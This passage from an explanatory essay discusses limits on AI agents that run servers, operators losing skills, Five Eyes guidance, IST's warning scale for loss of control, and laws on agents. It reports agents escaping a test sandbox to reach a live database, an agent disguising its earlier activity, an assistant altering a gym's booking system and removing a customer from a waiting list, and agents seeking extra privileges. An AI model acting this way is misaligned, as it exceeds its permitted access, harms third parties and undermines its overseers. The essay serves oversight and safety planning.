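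A second supplier's agent could explain the code to the operator, probably much faster than the operator could read it all from scratch. With a read-only account, the agent could do little damage. Operators at the plants that Bainbridge studied lacked this advantage, because they could not get an explanation from a broken control system. However, the agent's explanation might be wrong, and an operator who has never worked on the server would struggle to notice.

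Bainbridge's own, stricter answer was that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace they can follow, even if those are technically less efficient. Under that rule, agents would make fewer and simpler changes. A company could apply the rule only to the few systems it can't do without, such as payments and backups, and let agents work at full speed on the rest.

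### Going back, and what it costs

People have sometimes taken work back from automated systems. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual unless managers were present. They evidently had the right, the knowledge and the skill to do so. The payments company Klarna promised to rehire customer-service staff.

The Norwegian clinics are the best-measured case because they kept measuring results after withdrawing their software. Experienced doctors showed no detectable decline, but inexperienced doctors lost most of the benefit they had gained from the software, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. However, the clinics had planned the withdrawal and kept all their doctors.

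A company that has let its operators go would pay much more to take the work back. Nobody seems to have published the cost for server operations, but the number of operators needed is easy to estimate. Suppose a retailer's agents handle ten incidents a day, or 70 a week. At Google's limit of two incidents per shift, people would need 35 shifts to handle them. If each operator is on call for two shifts a week and spends the remaining time on other work, the retailer needs 18 operators. If it has kept four, they can handle 16 of the 70 weekly incidents.

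The retailer could reduce incidents by stopping all changes to its systems. Changes cause 70% of Google's outages. If they cause the same share of the retailer's incidents, a freeze would leave 21 incidents a week, enough work for six operators. Four operators working some overtime could nearly handle that for a while. People may therefore be able to take back the work of running a slower version of the business long before they could run all of it.

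The retailer can't keep the freeze in place indefinitely, because its servers need security updates and its competitors will keep improving their websites. The freeze gives it a few weeks to hire operators, if any are available. Fan cites early studies that found that junior hiring fell at companies that adopted AI. These findings give some support to the worry that companies could all stop training operators at about the same time.

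## Which limits can be set early and which must wait

A retailer can fall back on four operators only if it has kept four operators, and it had to make that choice long before its agents failed. Other safeguards can wait until an agent starts work, and a few depend on research that nobody has finished. The best time to act therefore differs from one safeguard to the next, and depends largely on what someone has to know before setting it:

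| When to set the limit | What someone has to know first | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent can change anything | How the server works and what the business can't afford to lose | Separate identity, narrow rights, delayed deletion, isolated backups, a list of excluded uses |
| When the agent takes over work | How this agent behaves on this server, and who supervises it | Approval gates, staged autonomy, drills |
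| When better evidence exists | What a model is capable of, and whether its goals are sound | Capability thresholds, proof of alignment |

### Before the agent can change anything

An agent should have its own identity from the start, because separating it from a person's later is laborious. Creating an account for a new agent takes minutes. But if the shop's agent has borrowed an engineer's key for two years, forty scripts may also use that key, and someone has to find them all before cancelling it. Rights are also easier to add than to remove. If an agent lacks a right it needs, a repair fails and somebody adds it, but removing a right it doesn't need may break something that nobody remembers.

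Delayed deletion and isolated backups are worth having even if the agent never gets write access, because people also delete the wrong files. Setting them up requires no knowledge of language models. Railway extended its deletion delay to cover requests made by programs within a week of the PocketOS incident, so it probably could have made the change before the incident.

To write a list of excluded uses, the owner has to judge how bad a failure would be, but not how likely the agent is to fail. The shop's list might include backups, staff accounts and payment records. People will agree on the list more easily before anyone has built a product that depends on an excluded use.

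The owner should also measure how well people do the work now, a baseline that Casner and colleagues lacked for their pilots. The shop can time its operator restoring the database this week, but it can't get that figure after two years with an agent.

Early measures matter most where recovery would be impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes catastrophes in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it. The second kind requires immediate investment in resilience to restrict what an AI system could attack. The shop's nearest equivalent is a leak of customer data, so from the first day the shop has to restrict what the agent can read.

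None of these measures prevents dependence, because none of them keeps operators in practice.

### When the agent takes over work

The right design for an approval gate depends on how many requests the agent makes and how often they are wrong, which the system's owner can learn only once the agent is working. Before then, the owner can build the mechanism that refuses unapproved commands, but will probably revise the list of approved commands in the first month of use.

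The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want an agent's autonomy to grow in stages and to shrink after failures. They recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the shop could return its agent to read-only access if three of its requests are refused in a week. The owner should set that limit before coming to rely on the agent, because afterwards the owner will find reasons to raise it.

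Operators have little need for drills in running the server without an agent while they still do the work every day. Once an agent does it, the owner can protect the drills from cuts by making the agent's credential expire every ninety days unless the operators have spent an afternoon running the server without it. A manager who wanted to cancel the drill would then have to give up the agent too.

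### What nobody can measure yet

Some proposed limits depend on what a model can do or what goals it has. A government might bar agents above a certain capability level from running a power grid, but researchers have not agreed on the levels. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of current tests, and that the tests only partly reproduce real conditions. They say these weaknesses make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A government might also require proof that an agent's goals match its owner's, but such proof may never arrive, and Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research think that even a well-aligned system could malfunction badly.

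People can still set a limit without this evidence. An electricity company can decide today to keep agents away from its control systems and to reconsider in two years. It needs the evidence only to lift the limit. The danger is that the evidence never seems good enough, so the temporary exclusion becomes permanent and the company loses the repairs the agents would have made.

### What six security agencies advise

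The most detailed official advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, relies heavily on measures that an owner can set early. Six agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency, and the national cyber-security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

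The agencies sort the risks into five classes:

- *Privilege*: an agent has more rights than it needs, and anyone who takes it over gets them too.
- *Design and configuration*: people set the system up badly. In one hypothetical case, a customer-support agent has its permissions checked only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over one of its components can keep using the old approval.
- *Behaviour*: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, deceives people, or follows an attacker's instructions.
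- *Structural*: errors spread between connected agents. One agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true.
- *Accountability*: several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can work out from the logs which of them caused it.

An owner can reduce most of these risks by changing the system around the model, without knowing much about the model itself.

The agencies' main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. At the shop, a logging setting that turned itself off after a day would have prevented the full disk more simply than any agent could repair it.

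Until security practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Under that advice, the shop's second disk for deleted files is worth its price.

This advice fits awkwardly with the document's first sentence, where the agencies write that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical work. Both can be true, since a power company could let an agent sort maintenance requests without giving it any access to the grid. But the agencies also explain how to issue credentials for high-impact actions, and how to combine several agents' agreement with a person's approval when the stakes are high. Organisations that used agents only for low-risk tasks wouldn't need that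 guidance. The agencies apparently expect many organisations to go further than they recommend, and want to limit the damage.

It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks are low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice on 11 August, after a news report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Most people would call booking a gym class low-risk. The risk came from what the assistant could change in somebody else's system, so an owner should judge an agent's access as well as its task.

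### Eight months with restricted agents

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes more than 20 agents that work under tight limits in a large cloud business. They help to run network equipment across hundreds of data centres.

The agents can read information from core systems and network devices but cannot change them. When an agent finds a repair, it passes the work to a *playbook*, a fixed series of steps that people have written, tested and approved. An agent never has more rights than the person it acts for, and further rules might limit it to ten devices during an open incident. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start that process.

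This arrangement falls between proposing and acting alone, because the agent chooses a repair but only from a list. At the shop, it could run a playbook that compresses old debugging logs, but it could not write its own command that also removed the transaction logs.

Over eight months, Malik and colleagues counted no unauthorised changes. They detected and blocked 47 attempts to gain extra privileges. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set because the models hallucinated abilities. The controls wrongly refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations. If that rate applies to the agents' 450 daily operations, the controls wrongly refuse one or two a day, a small drawback given the protection they provide.

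The result is encouraging, but it is self-reported and no outsider has checked it. The count would miss any change that got past the controls unnoticed. It would also miss an approved playbook that an agent ran on the wrong device, because that change was authorised. The account also has no comparison group of agents with wider rights. Even if none of the 1,474 playbook runs had caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 500.

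The zero is therefore better evidence that the locks worked than that the agents behaved well. It is still useful to owners, because they can install locks before they can measure an agent's intentions.

The restrictions also have a drawback for the shop. An agent can work only while the person it acts for has an active session, so it may be unavailable for incidents outside working hours. The shop's owner wanted an agent mainly for incidents at three in the morning. Malik and colleagues add that their rules can match patterns in names but can't express every limit that depends on meaning. For example, a rule can exclude every server whose name starts with "prod", but not every server that customers depend on.

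### Acting on warning signs

Some limits could wait until there are signs of trouble, if people agree beforehand on what the signs are. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose such a system for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks, and list seven kinds of behaviour to look for:

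- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulation of people;
- deception;
- attempts to avoid shutdown or correction;
- taking resources without authorisation;
- pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training, called goal misgeneralisation;
- a gradual decline in alignment during use.

They then define five warning levels above a baseline of zero, at which nobody has observed any of these signs:

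| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more signs together, or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
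| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is widespread |

The scale allows a compromise between acting early and waiting for evidence. People who disagree about how likely the danger is could still agree today that, for instance, no agent will get new rights while the level is 3, and that agents will lose write access to critical systems at level 4. Both actions are hypothetical. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define the signs but leave specific measures to later work, so the scale only describes the situation until someone assigns an action to each level.

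In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that people can still intervene and reverse what is happening at level 3, but may start to lose that ability at level 4. The scale is therefore least useful for the slow loss of skills and staff, which may not produce any of the seven signs. For example, a retailer's last experienced operator could retire while its agents were behaving perfectly.

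Warnings can also come too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the systems may already be widely used by level 4, which is another instance of the Collingridge dilemma. An owner who plans to withdraw agents at level 4 needs to have kept the operators who would replace them.

### Level 2, 3 or 4?

In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the scale to three sets of incidents from that summer. Two were the tests by Anthropic and AISI in which agents acted against outsiders. In the third, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of an isolated test environment and reached a live database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up.

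The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rated the incidents at level 2 because they had reached real systems and had one sign in common, taking resources without authorisation. That rating seems too low by the wording of IST's own scale. Two signs in the same system are enough for level 3, and IST identified two in the Hugging Face incident and three in AISI's worst case. The newer models also succeeded where earlier ones gave up, which suggests that the behaviour is becoming more sophisticated, another criterion for level 3.

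Level 4 is harder to judge, because its definition doesn't make clear whether one item on the list is enough. If it is, AISI's case qualifies, because one agent showed three signs and tried to disguise its earlier activity. But AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so the case stays below level 4 by Verma's test of reversibility. Level 3 therefore fits best. The argument for level 2 is that the agents were in a few unusual tests with some protections switched off, rather than doing ordinary work.

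The same events can fit three different levels of the scale, so someone has to decide which level applies before the scale can trigger action. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level the world had reached. IST, a think tank, did give a rating in August, but nobody is required to act on it.

After the Hugging Face incident, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve records. Campaigners asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. OpenAI engaged two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. METR said that its work would be brief and that it would not look for every underlying cause. These responses all sought information rather than restricting what agents could do.

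RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments develop emergency protocols for loss of control. A single company can do this more easily. Its owner can name an operator who sets the agent's level of access and has the right to withdraw its credential without asking permission.

### What the law requires, and of whom

Few AI rules currently bind a company that uses an agent, as opposed to one that develops the model inside it:

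| Rule or commitment | Binding in December 2026? | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on human oversight | No, they start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Developers and users of high-risk AI systems |
| EU duty to support AI literacy | Yes | Companies that develop or use AI systems |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Model developers |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of the most advanced models |
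| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | Six technology companies |
| Bills in the US Congress | No | Mainly model developers |
| Five Eyes guidance | No, it is advice | Organisations that build or use agents |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that people keep real control. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, interrupt them, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on them too much. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator who could not stop an agent would probably not meet that standard.

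The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Companies therefore benefit from introducing agents before the deadline. How long the exemption lasts may depend on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

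Most operations agents will probably never fall under these duties. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for counting AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, and the shop's agent meets none of them. The system must be a safety component, it must be used to run listed infrastructure such as electricity or critical digital services, and the company using it must be one its government has designated as critical.

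Even a large cloud company's agent might not qualify as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system, but excludes AI that manages trouble tickets or optimises the network. The rules would therefore probably not cover an agent that could disable every server in the centre. But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can also count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its purpose. An agent that ran the servers behind a power grid's shutdown controls might qualify on that basis.

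The literacy duty applies to ordinary companies now, but the European Union weakened it in July. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that staff know enough. A retailer could probably comply by training staff to use its agents, even if they never practised running its servers without them. Older laws can be more demanding. The EU's NIS2 directive on cyber-security covers backups and access control at many companies in sectors such as energy, banking and cloud computing, whether or not they use AI.

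Model developers face more duties. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EU duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the code's commitments, which requires a developer to decide who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The commitment settles who decides only within the company that makes the model.

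Apollo Research lists California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, among recent legal frameworks that deal with loss of control. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and requires the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It places no such duties on a retailer that gives one of those models administrator rights.

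At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

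Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, but none has become law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate AI systems for risks including loss of control. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the bill's definition of loss of control includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions or operating beyond its intended scope. That definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary mistakes by agents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three later proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

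Rules for developers can make agents safer for all their users, for example if better testing produces models that overstep less often. But a developer can't see whether a retailer keeps its backups on the same disk as its database, or has dismissed its last human operator. Most of the measures that can be taken early are up to the companies that use agents, and many of those companies are still not required to take them.
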